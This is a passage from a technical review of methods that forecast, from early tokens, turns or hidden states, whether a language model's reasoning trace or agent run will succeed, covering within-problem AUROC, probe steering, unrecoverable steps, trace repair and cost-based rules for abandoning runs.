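A within-problem AUROC of 0.5 after four tokens should also not be surprising. The first four tokens will seldom change the chance of success by much, so there is little for any forecaster to detect. What to expect at 512 tokens is less obvious. The attempts may still have similar chances of success, or their chances may differ and the probe misses the difference. Rollouts from these prefixes would show which is the case, but Bulut worked only with existing traces.

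### Attempts that rush to an answer

Attempts at a few problems can differ early even when the average over all 22 shows no difference. Bulut therefore trained a separate probe for each problem on some of its attempts and tested it on the rest. After four tokens, the average AUROC was no better than guessing, but three problems had AUROCs of 0.92, 0.84 and 0.78. In the first two, the failed traces were four to six times shorter than the successful ones. The model sometimes answered with very little reasoning, and the probes could detect this from the opening tokens. The third result may be due to chance, because when Bulut shuffled the labels, the highest AUROC among the problems sometimes reached 0.76.

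These three problems contain only 84 of the 2,178 failures, so they hardly affect the average, which gives more weight to problems with more failures. No early signal appeared in the problems the model failed most often.

Kirin found a similar signal across a whole task. It tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic questions. A probe read the hidden states over the first 48 tokens of traces that hadn't yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions, the probe's pooled AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a baseline that used the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote.

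On a second set, Kirin gave the baseline simple facts about the question, such as how many steps its proof required. The baseline reached 0.681, about the same as the probe's 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, so adding the hidden states improved on the baseline by about 0.05, with an interval from just below zero to 0.11. On the first set, where the baseline had no facts about the question, the gain was 0.24.

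But when Kirin compared a right and a wrong attempt at the same question, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs (interval 64% to 83%). Difficulty can't explain this, because the question is the same for both attempts. The probe seems to detect that the model is about to answer too soon, as in two of the problems that Bulut examined. In a larger set of 237 pairs, which includes these 73, the wrong attempt stated its answer first in 78% of pairs. The probe ranked 76% of those pairs correctly, but only 52% of the others.

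The sign of haste is also in the text, since a classifier using only the words in the question and the first 48 tokens did as well as the probe on these pairs. It is unclear how common such signals are. The probe was right in 57% of pairs on a closely related model and in 53% on GSM8K. Both intervals included 50% but extended above 60%, so neither result rules out a moderate signal.

### Training on attempts at the same question

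A probe trained on attempts at many different questions can reduce its penalty most easily by recognising hard questions. Training that removed this option might make the probe better at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same question. He, Xiong and colleagues developed a method called PAIR to train probes this way (*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories*, 2026). They sampled 32 traces per question from each of four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, MATH-500 and a logic task.

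They first tested an ordinary probe 15% of the way through the trace. On the three benchmarks, its average AUROC was 0.68, 0.66 and 0.72 across questions, but 0.55, 0.51 and 0.52 within questions. The 15% point depends on the trace's final length, and this should, if anything, have helped the probe.

PAIR instead trains on pairs of hidden states, h⁺ from a successful attempt and h⁻ from a failed attempt at the same question. If s is the score, the penalty for each pair is

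−log [1 / (1 + e^−(s(h⁺) − s(h⁻)))],

which is small when the successful attempt scores much higher. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that raises both equally, such as an easy question, cancels out. PAIR trains a separate linear scorer for each phase of the reasoning.

In the final phase, PAIR's within-question AUROC ranged from 0.61 to 0.94 over the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. An ordinary probe applied a quarter of the way through the reasoning scored 0.48 to 0.69. Most of this difference could come from the later position, but in ten of the twelve combinations PAIR also beat an ordinary probe that read the hidden state just before the answer. PAIR's larger training set may have helped too, since it included up to 32 traces per question and the ordinary probes trained on one. PAIR's results show that hidden states can contain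 plenty of information about the attempt by the end of the reasoning.

It shows much less about early forecasts. The phases depend on how many steps the finished trace has. With five phases, step j of a trace with L steps belongs to phase 1 + 4(j − 1)/(L − 1), rounded to the nearest whole number. Step 3 is in phase 5 if the trace has three steps and in phase 2 if it has nine. So nobody can know which scorer to use until the trace ends, or perhaps until the model starts to write its conclusion. He and colleagues also report that separation generally improves in later phases.

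They then used the learned directions to steer Llama-3.1-8B as it generated new traces. When a hidden state scored lower than is typical in successful attempts, they pushed it toward a higher score.

| Benchmark | Accuracy without steering | With steering | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 84.6% | 38.7% | 3.3% |
| MATH-500 | 42.0% | 47.3% | 12.6% | 4.7% |
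| Logic task | 74.6% | 76.0% | 57.8% | 17.9% |

Steering only in the first phase produced most of the gain on GSM8K and all of it on the other two benchmarks. This is the best evidence here that early hidden states affect the outcome. It is consistent with the failure of early probes to rank attempts, because steering in a helpful direction could improve the reasoning even if unsteered attempts hardly differ along that direction.

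The evidence is limited. The MATH-500 test had 150 questions, so by these percentages 11 answers became right and 3 became wrong. The logic figures fit a test of 75 questions in which 11 answers became right and 10 became wrong. He and colleagues report no comparison with equally strong pushes in random directions, so some of the changes may come simply from disturbing the model.

### Agents

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested predictors for agents on much more data. Their four collections contain 80,036 runs by three Llama-3 models on software tasks, 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B on software tasks, 6,834 runs by 17 models in ten domains, and ten attempts by each of two models at 500 software tasks. Their own predictors used features such as message lengths, errors, repetition and the words in the run so far. The results for the Llama runs follow.

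| Information used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| First 5 turns | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| First 10 turns | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| First 20 turns | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Failure rate of other runs by the same model at the task | 0.95 | 0.50 |

(For the within-task figure in the last row, every run gets the task's overall failure rate, which avoids the problem of failures always scoring higher.)

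Among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten, so the rise isn't only an effect of short runs dropping out. Training a predictor directly on pairs from the same task, as PAIR does, gave an AUROC of only 0.547 after five turns.

For Qwen3-Coder, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from turn 2 to turn 20, while the pooled AUROC was about 0.67. Judged by the pooled AUROC alone, the predictor would seem to work about as well for Qwen3-Coder as for the Llama models.

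The text might be missing information that the hidden states contain. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained probes on the hidden states of the two models with ten attempts per task, after one, three, five and ten turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.51 for both models. They calculated the test's sensitivity for one collection, where it could reliably have detected an AUROC of about 0.554, so a weak signal may exist but a strong one is unlikely. A baseline that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at all four points, but it was also at chance within tasks.

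Other researchers' predictors did no better early on. Before the Qwen3-Coder agent had done anything, one of them, EarlyEval, had a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72, but its within-task AUROC could only be 0.5. The within-task AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps.

In most of these results the signal grows with depth, as it would for a perfect forecaster. *Last Step Matters* (2026) also found that agents' uncertainty becomes informative late. Averaged over 15 combinations of model and benchmark, none of its five uncertainty measures had an AUROC above 0.60 halfway through a run, and all were below 0.70 at the 90% mark. The confidence that agents stated in words did best, but its AUROC jumped to 0.85 only when the run was complete.

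### Stronger models are harder to predict

The contrast between Llama and Qwen3-Coder may be related to model capability. Across the 17 models in the third collection, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that within-task AUROC tended to be lower for more capable models (correlation −0.66). The AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model and 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. Among the Llama models, the AUROC at ten turns was 0.64 for the 8-billion-parameter version and 0.57 for the 405-billion-parameter version.

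The figures for individual models are rough, because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 59 per model. The models also differ in more than capability. Still, the pattern is plausible. A weak agent may fail obviously, for example by repeating a command that doesn't work, while a strong one may make a subtle mistake in a run that looks sensible. If so, early warnings will become less useful as agents improve, unless the warning systems improve too.

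Differences in capability also complicate comparisons between runs by different models. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), seven models each attempted the same 500 software issues once. Any two runs at the same issue therefore come from different models, and a predictor can rank them just by recognising the stronger model.

To detect this, Shi and Assunção separated the pairs in which the weaker model failed from the upsets, in which the stronger model failed. A predictor that had learned to judge the run itself should score above 0.5 on both groups. The table shows results for runs still going after 20 steps.

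| Basis of the score | Pooled | Same issue | Weaker model failed | Stronger model failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many of 16 other models fail the issue | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The model's overall failure rate | 0.57 | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Words in the last eight steps | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Words in the whole run so far | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.42 |

The predictor reaches a same-issue AUROC of 0.61 mostly by reproducing the ranking of the models, rather than by judging the individual run. We can tell because it does worse than guessing when a weaker model succeeds and a stronger one fails. Its input doesn't include the models' names, but presumably each model's style reveals which one it is.

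Shi and Assunção then added the predictors' scores to a baseline that used issue difficulty and model identity. In all 18 versions they tried, including some based on a small language model, the change in pooled AUROC stayed within the margin of 0.02 they had set in advance. This is stronger evidence that the scores add little to pooled AUROC than a failure to find an improvement would be. However, the baseline already had an AUROC of 0.93, and only 0.34% of the pairs compared came from the same issue, so even a useful predictor might have changed the pooled figure very little. Their other test avoids this problem by comparing only within issues. In that test, the change for the predictor that used the whole run so far was −0.011, with an interval of −0.024 to +0.002.

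A better predictor would have a lot to explain. In a separate collection, where two Llama models attempted each of 522 issues at least four times, Shi and Assunção attribute 42% of the variation in outcomes to differences between runs by the same model on the same issue. But some of that variation comes from random draws late in the run, which no early forecast could anticipate.

### Comparing a run with others at the same task

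The predictors in these agent studies were trained on other tasks, so they could use only signs of failure common to many tasks. The useful signs may be more specific, such as whether the agent in a customer service task looked up the right order.

Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026), in *Divergent Paths*, tested this with labelled runs of the same task. They collected 50 runs per task from each of three models, on benchmarks for customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, and left out tasks where ten trial runs all had the same outcome. They used a text-embedding model to convert each action and each response from the environment into a list of numbers. For each task, they trained a classifier on about 33 runs and used it to predict the outcomes of the rest. The best type of classifier had within-task AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.95, depending on the model and benchmark.

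The paper's own predictor, Precog-RM, learns from many tasks how to represent a run. For a new task, it checks whether a run is closer to the average success or the average failure. With two labelled successes and two labelled failures, it matched the per-task classifiers that had eight of each.

These results are for finished runs, but Gill and colleagues also trained a second version of Precog-RM for unfinished ones and acted on its forecasts only when it was at least 90% confident. On the customer service benchmark, it reached that confidence early in 45% of runs, and 84% of those forecasts were right. For function calling, the figures were 37% and 90%. On the medical benchmark, its accuracy was near chance. The contrast with the other agent studies suggests that runs contain evidence that general predictors miss, although high accuracy takes no skill on a task that nearly always fails.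 Such evidence may not help much early in a mathematics problem, where Bulut's probes, trained separately for each problem, mostly found nothing in the first 512 tokens.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for judging unfinished runs of the same coding task before their outcomes are known. A language model compares the runs, writes criteria suited to that task and stage, and scores each run against them. Only the most promising runs continue. The table shows the share of 500 software tasks solved when choosing from eight candidates.

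| Agent | Random choice | Choosing after 20 turns | After 60 turns | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 58.6% | 64.8% | 67.6% | 76.2% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 64.5% | 68.6% | 71.4% | 78.6% |

All the candidates are runs by one model at one task, so the gain over random choice can't come from recognising easy tasks or strong models. The method achieves about a third of the possible improvement after 20 turns and about half after 60. A scorer that other researchers had already trained on agent runs did slightly worse than random choice after 20 turns. Yao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning experiments with a smaller agent, using earlier runs to write the criteria for each task in advance. The scores agreed with the final outcomes in only about 60% to 65% of pairs, which is close to what Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured for the Llama agents after 10 to 20 turns.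 A signal this weak can evidently still be useful for choosing among runs.

### What a sound test reports

A study that claims to judge attempts in progress should report within-problem AUROC, computed only from pairs of attempts by the same model, alongside the pooled figure. How it averages over problems also matters. He et al. count every problem equally, while the main average in Bulut gives more weight to problems with many failures. A signal found only in problems that the model rarely fails would be much more visible in an average like He et al.'s.

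The test also needs enough problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. Suppose the model makes ten attempts at each of m problems and solves each problem five times. A formula in Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues implies that the within-problem AUROC of a useless predictor will vary around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.19/√m. A study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect if the true AUROC is about 2.8 standard deviations above 0.5. With 100 problems, the smallest AUROC it can detect with that probability is about 0.55, and detecting 0.52 would take about 720 problems. A study that finds no effect should report the smallest AUROC it could have detected.

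If there is only one attempt per problem, the evaluation depends on a strong question-only baseline. Beating a weak one, such as the length of the problem's text, proves little. A good baseline would use success rates on the same problem, from the same model or others, and would include the model's identity if the data mix several models. The evaluation should also state whether the predictor had labelled attempts at the same problem, as in the work of Gill and colleagues, because an operator facing a new problem won't have any. Checkpoints should be at fixed numbers of tokens or turns, with the same group of runs at each.

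Rollouts from a sample of the prefixes would make the results much easier to interpret. They would show how much the attempts' chances of success differ at that point, and therefore how well any forecaster could do. A within-problem AUROC of 0.55 would be poor if 0.90 were possible, but close to the best possible if the limit were 0.56.

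## The step after which a trace cannot recover

When a model solves a problem on some attempts but not others, each failed trace started with some chance of success and lost it along the way. If an operator knew where this happened, they could have the model continue from an earlier point, which might take less work than starting again. Subhnil and colleagues precisely define the point where the chance is lost and test whether hidden states can be used to locate it.

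### The best reachable value

The continuation value can fall and then rise again, so a low value at one step doesn't show that a trace is lost. The *best reachable value* at step t is the highest continuation value at that step or any later step of the same trace:

V*_t = max(V_t, V_{t+1}, …, V_T).

A prefix is *recoverable* if its best reachable value is above 0.1. The *unrecoverable step* is the first step where that value is 0.1 or less. The best reachable value never rises, because later steps have fewer values to take the maximum over. A trace that becomes unrecoverable therefore stays unrecoverable.

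Suppose a failed trace has five steps, and so six prefixes including the bare problem.

| Step | What the model does | Continuation value | Best reachable value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 1 | chooses a good method | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | makes a sign error | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 3 | corrects the sign, but leaves a messy equation | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 4 | drops a term | 0.08 | 0.08 |
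| 5 | simplifies the result | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The continuation value is lowest after step 2, but the model then corrects its mistake. The unrecoverable step is step 4, where the model permanently loses its chance of success. The easiest way to locate this step is to find the last prefix with a value above 0.1 and take the next step.

Large recoveries like the one at step 3 can't be very common. If a trace with a value of 0.05 had more than a one-in-six chance of climbing back to 0.30, its chance of success would be more than 0.30/6 = 0.05, which contradicts the starting value.

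Earlier methods would often pick step 2 in this example. *Self-Explore* (2024) looks for the first step from which no sampled rollout succeeds. With eight rollouts, step 2 would qualify about two-thirds of the time. The method also picks a later step when it samples more rollouts, presumably because a larger sample is more likely to include a rare success. *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning* (2024) looks for a step with a low estimated value. Subhnil and colleagues found that the step with the lowest estimate was the unrecoverable one in only 15.4% of cases for their 4-billion-parameter model and 12.5% for their 8-billion-parameter model. With so few rollouts, many estimates are zero, including some for steps before the trace recovers.

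With a threshold of 0.1, one lucky success may not be enough for a prefix to count as recoverable. Subhnil and colleagues used at most 16 rollouts per prefix, and one success in 16 is a rate of 0.0625, which is below the threshold. One success in eight is 0.125, which is high enough for the prefix to count as recoverable.

*Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) uses a different definition for agents that operate websites. A run is recoverable if any sequence of actions within the remaining step limit would complete the task, even one the agent would almost never choose. This definition would be too generous for written reasoning, because a model with enough tokens left could always write that everything so far was wrong and start again. A definition based on the continuation value accounts for how likely the model is to start again.

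### Three kinds of failed trace

Subhnil and colleagues use the best reachable value to sort failed traces into three groups. In a *capability gap*, this value is 0.1 or less from the start. A *lost trace* is recoverable at first but later has an unrecoverable step, which they call a "PIT". A *near miss* stays recoverable to the end of the reasoning but still gives a wrong answer.

Each group needs a different remedy. For a capability gap, another attempt by the same model has at most a 10% chance of success, so the operator might use a stronger model, provide a hint or ask a person. For a near miss, the model can continue again from the end of its reasoning. If the value there is 0.3, five new continuations will include at least one right answer 83% of the time, although the operator still has to recognise it.

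When a trace is lost, the operator should go back to an earlier prefix, but not necessarily the last recoverable one. In the example above, returning to step 3 would give the model a 30% chance, while returning to step 1 would give it 60%.

Subhnil and colleagues sorted all the failed traces of two Qwen3 models on hard mathematics problems:

| Kind of failure | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
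|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 56% | 53% |
| Lost trace | 39% | 38% |
| Near miss | 5% | 9% |

Some of the capability gaps may reflect only the token limit, since the original attempts could use about 16,000 tokens but the rollouts stopped at 4,096.

In most lost traces, the best reachable value was already low just before the unrecoverable step, and it exceeded 0.25 in only a minority of cases. A trace counts as lost whether that value falls from 0.12 to 0.08 or from 0.60 to zero.

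### Why a prefix may not determine the step

The best reachable value, like many outcome-based signatures, depends on what comes later in the trace. Suppose a prefix has a continuation value of 0.08. With probability 0.2, the next step identifies a mistake and the value rises to 0.40. Otherwise the value falls to zero.

If the model notices the mistake but still ends with a wrong answer, the best reachable value at the original prefix was 0.40, so the prefix was recoverable. If the model doesn't notice, the best reachable value was 0.08, and the prefix was already unrecoverable. The prefix is the same in both cases, so no one can tell from its text or hidden states which case applies.

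Subhnil and colleagues prove that a function of the prefix can give the exact best reachable value only if that value is the same for every failed trace that continues from the prefix. They also prove that the prefix determines the unrecoverable step only if that step is the same in all of those traces.

An uncertain outcome doesn't necessarily create this problem. If the continuation value stays at 0.40 until the model samples its final answer, nobody can know whether the answer will be right, but the best reachable value is certainly 0.40.

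The result also doesn't prevent a probe from estimating averages. In the example with the unnoticed mistake, 12% of all continuations fail even though the mistake is noticed, and 80% fail with it unnoticed. A probe could therefore estimate that the prefix was recoverable in 13% of failed traces (0.12/0.92). When the continuation value is very low, even the exact classification is nearly certain. From a value of 0.01, the chance of ever rising back above 0.1 is at most 10%, by the same argument that limits large recoveries.

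Subhnil and colleagues didn't measure how much the best reachable value varies among traces with the same prefix, and they don't use the argument to explain their experimental results. The argument couldn't explain why their main probe for locating the step failed, because that probe reads finished traces.

### What the probes detect

Subhnil and colleagues' outcome-trained probe, which they call the confidence probe, reached an AUROC of about 0.81. A classifier using eleven features of the text, such as how often the model checks its work, reached 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one. The hidden states therefore improved prediction, but by less than the margin of 0.05 that they had set in advance. These pooled AUROCs may also partly reflect problem difficulty.

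They then counted the failed traces that the probe missed, meaning those it gave at least a 50% chance of being correct. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it missed 81% of lost traces, 80% of capability gaps and 47% of near misses. For the smaller model, the figures were 71%, 72% and 49%. The high rates are partly due to the cutoff, because about 83% of the larger model's traces were correct and so most scores were above 50%. An operator could catch more failures with a higher cutoff, but would also get more false alarms.

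More surprisingly, the confidence probe usually scored lost traces higher than near misses. A perfect forecaster would score them lower, because the value at the end of the reasoning is by definition at most 0.1 for a lost trace and above 0.1 for a near miss. With the larger model, a random lost trace outscored a random near miss 76% of the time. The probe also missed lost traces more often, and trace length, problem difficulty, the position of the answer and the best reachable value at the start explained only part of that gap. After adjusting for them, the gap was still 12.5 percentage points for the larger model and 3.7 for the smaller one.

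Perhaps the model has settled on a wrong answer in many lost traces, and the probe has learned that settled answers are usually right. *A Full-Ledger Counterfactual Audit of Adaptive Reasoning* (2026) provides some indirect support. It repeatedly made models answer partway through their reasoning and then let them continue for another 256 tokens. When Qwen3's current answer was wrong but matched all its recent answers, only 10.3% of the continuations reached the right answer, compared with 31.3% when fewer than half of the recent answers matched.

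Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, using rollout success rates as targets for failed traces and outcome labels for correct ones, and it reversed the order. A random lost trace outscored a random near miss only 40% of the time with the larger model and 36% with the smaller one. They suspect that the training target caused the reversal, because near misses by definition end with higher rollout success rates. But the two probes also differ in which steps they can attend to, how they weight the steps and how long they train, so the experiment can't isolate the cause. It does show that the confidence probe's ordering doesn't come from the hidden states alone.

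Another classifier's task was to distinguish capability gaps from lost traces in finished, failed attempts. Its AUROC was 0.72 for the larger model, compared with 0.67 for the best baseline without hidden states. For the smaller model, the figures were 0.67 and 0.62.

### Locating the step from trace length

Unrecoverable steps tend to come late. The median is about 70% of the way through a trace for the smaller model and 75% for the larger one. Subhnil and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a *length rule*, which always predicts the step a fixed fraction of the way through a trace. With a fraction of 0.8 and steps numbered from 0 to 20, the rule predicts step 16. They chose the fraction that worked best on other problems and counted a prediction as correct if it was within two steps of the labelled one.

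At 4 billion parameters, a probe trained directly on the labelled steps and given whole traces found the step in 46.3% of 2,289 lost traces, compared with 46.9% for the length rule. The probe did worse than the rule in all ten training runs. The only probe tested at 8 billion parameters was trained to predict rollout success rates. It found the step 43% of the time, compared with 50% for the length rule. The length rule and these probes all need the finished trace, so they could not locate the step while the model was still generating it.

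The hidden states may still contain useful information. In each run, the smaller model's probe and the length rule disagreed on about a third of the traces, and when they disagreed, each was right about equally often. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 5.0), but under another version of the training the gain was 1.7 points and the interval included zero.

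Subhnil and colleagues simulated a search that uses rollouts to check every second prefix and then narrows down the location. It came within two steps of the labelled step in 80.4% of cases. This is much higher than the figures for the probes, but it isn't comparable with them because the search used the same rollout results that had produced the labels. It mainly shows that the search can reproduce the labels while checking only 6.6 prefixes per trace.

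The labels are noisy because they rest on 4 to 16 rollouts at every second step. Their agreement with a more thorough set of rollouts was 0.64 with eight rollouts and 0.75 with sixteen. Noise can also make the label too late, since a single lucky success near the end makes every earlier prefix look recoverable. Suppose ten late prefixes each have a true value of 0.02. With eight rollouts from each, there is an 80% chance that at least one rollout succeeds, which would give its prefix an estimated value of at least 0.125. This may partly explain why the measured steps come so late and a rule based on length does so well. Subhnil and colleagues reduced the problem by sampling 16 rollouts from some prefixes, but they used at most eight per prefix for the labels in the simulated search.

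They also discovered that a padding error had made them read many hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. As a result, for about half of the traces, the state they used for the final step came from an earlier step. They didn't repeat the experiments with the correct positions. They consider the noisy labels the more serious limitation, but either problem could hide a signal. The results therefore don't show that hidden states lack information about the unrecoverable step.

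### First errors come earlier

The first invalid step of a trace may come long before the unrecoverable one. In *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro, with some human checking, to label the steps of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's traces on competition mathematics problems. More than 85% of the changes from a valid step to an invalid one came in the first 30% of the trace. Subhnil and colleagues studied different models and problems, but the difference in timing between the two studies would make sense if models often have several chances to correct an early mistake.

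When Zhu and colleagues sampled new continuations from the last valid step, at least one continuation succeeded for somewhat more than 20% of the failed traces. Most of the other failures may be capability gaps, where the model had little chance of success even before it made an error. A small number of samples could also have missed some successes.

In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) tried to locate the first invalid step from hidden states. Their practical detector, called the student, reads a complete trace. Its accuracy was 92.9% on PRM800K but only 34.4% on ProcessBench, where a baseline using the model's uncertainty about its next tokens reached 46.3%. The student also failed to transfer between language models. Its AUROC for invalid steps was about 0.94 on the model it was trained on and between 0.33 and 0.59 on others.

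A second detector, the teacher, kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 across all three models. Alvarez and Baheri take this as evidence of a stable signal, but the teacher uses the correct labels of the trace it is judging. It measures how far each step lies from the average of the trace's valid steps, and the valid steps are closer partly because they are included in that average. With four valid steps and purely random hidden states, the average squared distance would still be 0.75 times the variance for valid steps and 1.25 times the variance for invalid ones. The teacher's AUROC may therefore overstate the signal in the hidden states.

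Agents' runs show a similar delay between a mistake and its consequences. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,184 failed runs on command-line tasks. Two people labelled each run, starting from draft labels by Claude Opus 4.6. The error that caused the failure came at a median of step 7. The point after which the agent never recovered came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of failure appeared at about step 16. In one run, an agent failed to enter the right folder at step 2, had committed to the wrong one by step 6, and saw an error message only at step 23.

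Nobody reran these agents from the points after which they never recovered, so another continuation might have succeeded. Labels based only on reading a run can easily be wrong about whether the agent could still have recovered. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) counts a step as an error only if it leads away from every path that could still solve the task, yet agents completed some tasks after steps it counted as errors.

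Zhao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read unfinished runs and judge whether they had passed the point of no recovery. Its positive judgments were correct 82% of the time, but it detected at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed this point. It flagged fewer than 9% of failures in advance, and its median warning time was zero steps.

### Repairing a failed trace

Going back to an earlier prefix helps only if the trace contains a good one. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) looked for the first false equation in failed attempts by a model that was right 27.8% of the time. Only 32.9% of the failures contained a false equation that could be located, and in about half of these it was in the first step. The paper concludes that at most 16% of the failures had a correct beginning worth keeping. That figure may be too low, because a trace can also fail without a false equation, for example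 when valid steps lead to a dead end, and such a trace can still have an early prefix with a high continuation value.

Jeon, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Inject a Turn, Not a Token*, found such prefixes in some of Qwen3-4B's failed traces. They sampled 16 continuations from each of ten points along a trace. In the examples they show, the success rate started high, then dropped sharply and stayed low. They trained a small network to choose where to cut a failed trace, using only the model's success rate after a cut as the training signal. After the cut, the model received a new message, "Resolve this concisely", and continued. A second small network decided which traces to correct. With both networks, average accuracy over four models and six benchmarks rose from 37.1% to 55.3%.

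The network scores each possible cut using only the text before it, so it can find a useful place to restart without locating the unrecoverable step. But some of the gain may come from asking the model to be concise, especially if many of the failed traces had run out of tokens. Sending the instructions as a new message clearly mattered, because inserting them into the model's own text had little effect.

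In *Failed Reasoning Traces Tell You What Is Fixable*, Islah, Abbes and colleagues (2026) asked which remedy each problem needs after a model fails it. They compared retrying with several ways of changing the model's token probabilities, such as raising the temperature at one point or mixing in the predictions of an earlier version of the model. Retrying was enough for 43% of the 1,423 problems, and none of the remedies worked for 20%. The remaining 37% were hard to solve by retrying, but another remedy worked better.

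Researchers sorted the problems into four groups using token probabilities from the failed attempts. Retrying solved 39.6% of the problems in one group and 65.1% in another, so these probabilities give some indication of whether another attempt will help. The researchers then used the probabilities to choose a remedy for each problem. On the 37% of problems that responded better to a remedy other than retrying, this raised the success rate from 16.3% with retrying to 28.5%. On the rest, it lowered the success rate by 7.2 percentage points, so there was no overall gain.

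The improvement on the 37% is also less impressive than it looks. Islah and colleagues selected these problems using the results of the remedies, so an operator wouldn't know in advance which problems belonged to this group. Their method doesn't distinguish lost traces from near misses, since a fresh attempt may solve either. The method can also be used only after the model has failed.

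## When a forecast is good enough to act on

Whether a forecast is good enough depends on what the operator will do with it. A weak signal can help the operator choose among eight attempts at one problem, while acting on a much stronger signal can waste tokens or turn successes into failures.

### What each decision requires

| Decision | What the operator has to know | Is the problem's difficulty enough? |
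|---|---|---|
| Stop because the answer is settled | whether more reasoning would change the answer | no |
| Abandon the run and start the problem again | whether finishing this run is worth more than a fresh start | no |
| Choose among parallel attempts | which attempts at this problem are more likely to succeed | no |
| Intervene in the run | how a warning or correction would change its chances | partly |
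| Move effort to another problem | how many tokens a success takes on each problem | mostly |

A problem's difficulty is the same for every attempt at it, so knowing the difficulty helps mainly with the last decision. To decide whether to abandon a run, the operator also needs a calibrated probability to weigh against the tokens it would still use.

### When to abandon a run

Suppose a model solves a problem in half of its attempts, each attempt takes 10,000 tokens, and the operator can recognise a right answer, for example by running tests. If every attempt runs to the end, a success takes 20,000 tokens on average. Halfway through an attempt, finishing it takes another 5,000 tokens. If its continuation value is v, it has a chance v of saving the 20,000 tokens that a success would otherwise take. Continuing therefore pays if

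20,000 × v > 5,000,

which means v > 0.25. A run with a value of 0.3 is worth finishing even though a fresh attempt is more likely to succeed, because half of its cost has already been paid.

Now suppose that halfway through, half of the attempts have a high value and half have a low value, and the operator abandons the low-value ones. The average attempt then takes 7,500 tokens.

| Values halfway | Within-problem AUROC | Tokens per success, finishing all | Tokens per success, abandoning the weaker half |
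|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.70 | 20,000 | 21,400 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.75 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.90 | 20,000 | 16,700 |

In the first row, the forecaster's values are all exact, but abandoning the weaker runs still lowers successes per token by 7%. In the last row, abandoning them raises successes per token by 20%.

In general, continuing is better than restarting if v is greater than the number of tokens left in this attempt divided by the number needed to succeed from scratch. A tenth of the way through, the cut-off in this example is 0.45, so a restart is justified even when the prospects are only slightly poor. But early forecasts are seldom accurate enough to distinguish 0.45 from 0.50.

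The cut-off also depends on the problem. If the model succeeds in only one attempt in 20, a success takes 200,000 tokens on average and the halfway cut-off is 0.025. An operator who applied a cut-off of 0.25 to every problem would abandon an attempt at this one even if its chance of success had risen to 0.20, four times the usual rate. A fixed cut-off works especially badly with a forecast that mostly reflects the problem's difficulty, because every new attempt will get the same low score and the operator will keep restarting.

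### Checking again and again

An operator who checks each run once can choose a cut-off that stops only 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. If the operator checks twenty times with the same cut-off and the false alarms are independent, 64% of those runs will be stopped (1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64). In practice, successive checks use much of the same evidence, so the figure will be between 5% and 64%.

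A perfect forecaster doesn't have this problem. Suppose the operator stops a run as soon as its continuation value falls to a. At that moment the chance of success is at most a, whatever the earlier values were, so the fraction of stopped runs that would have succeeded is also at most a. This holds however many times the operator checks. If a is 0.05 and half of all runs would succeed, the operator loses at most 5.3% of the good runs, because every 5 good runs stopped must come with at least 95 bad ones.

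Ordinary calibration doesn't give this protection. Suppose there are 500 runs that would succeed and 500 that would fail, and each check gives a forecast of 0.10 to a random 25 of the good runs and a random 225 of the bad ones. The forecast is calibrated at every check, since 10% of those 250 runs succeed. But after twenty independent checks, 321 good runs and practically all the bad ones have received it at least once. If the operator stops each run at its first low forecast, 39% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. This happens because each forecast ignores the earlier checks. A run that has gone through ten checks without a low forecast is almost certainly good, so one low forecast at the eleventh should count for little.

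A simple remedy is to set the cut-off using whole runs. For example, the operator can take 99 successful runs, record the lowest score each one reached, and stop a new run only if its score falls below the fifth-lowest of these minimums. If the new run will succeed and is comparable to the 99, its own minimum is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. The chance of stopping it is therefore 5%, however often the operator checks. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past scores to give guarantees about new ones. The 5% is an average over problems, so most of the false alarms may still fall on rare successes at hard problems.

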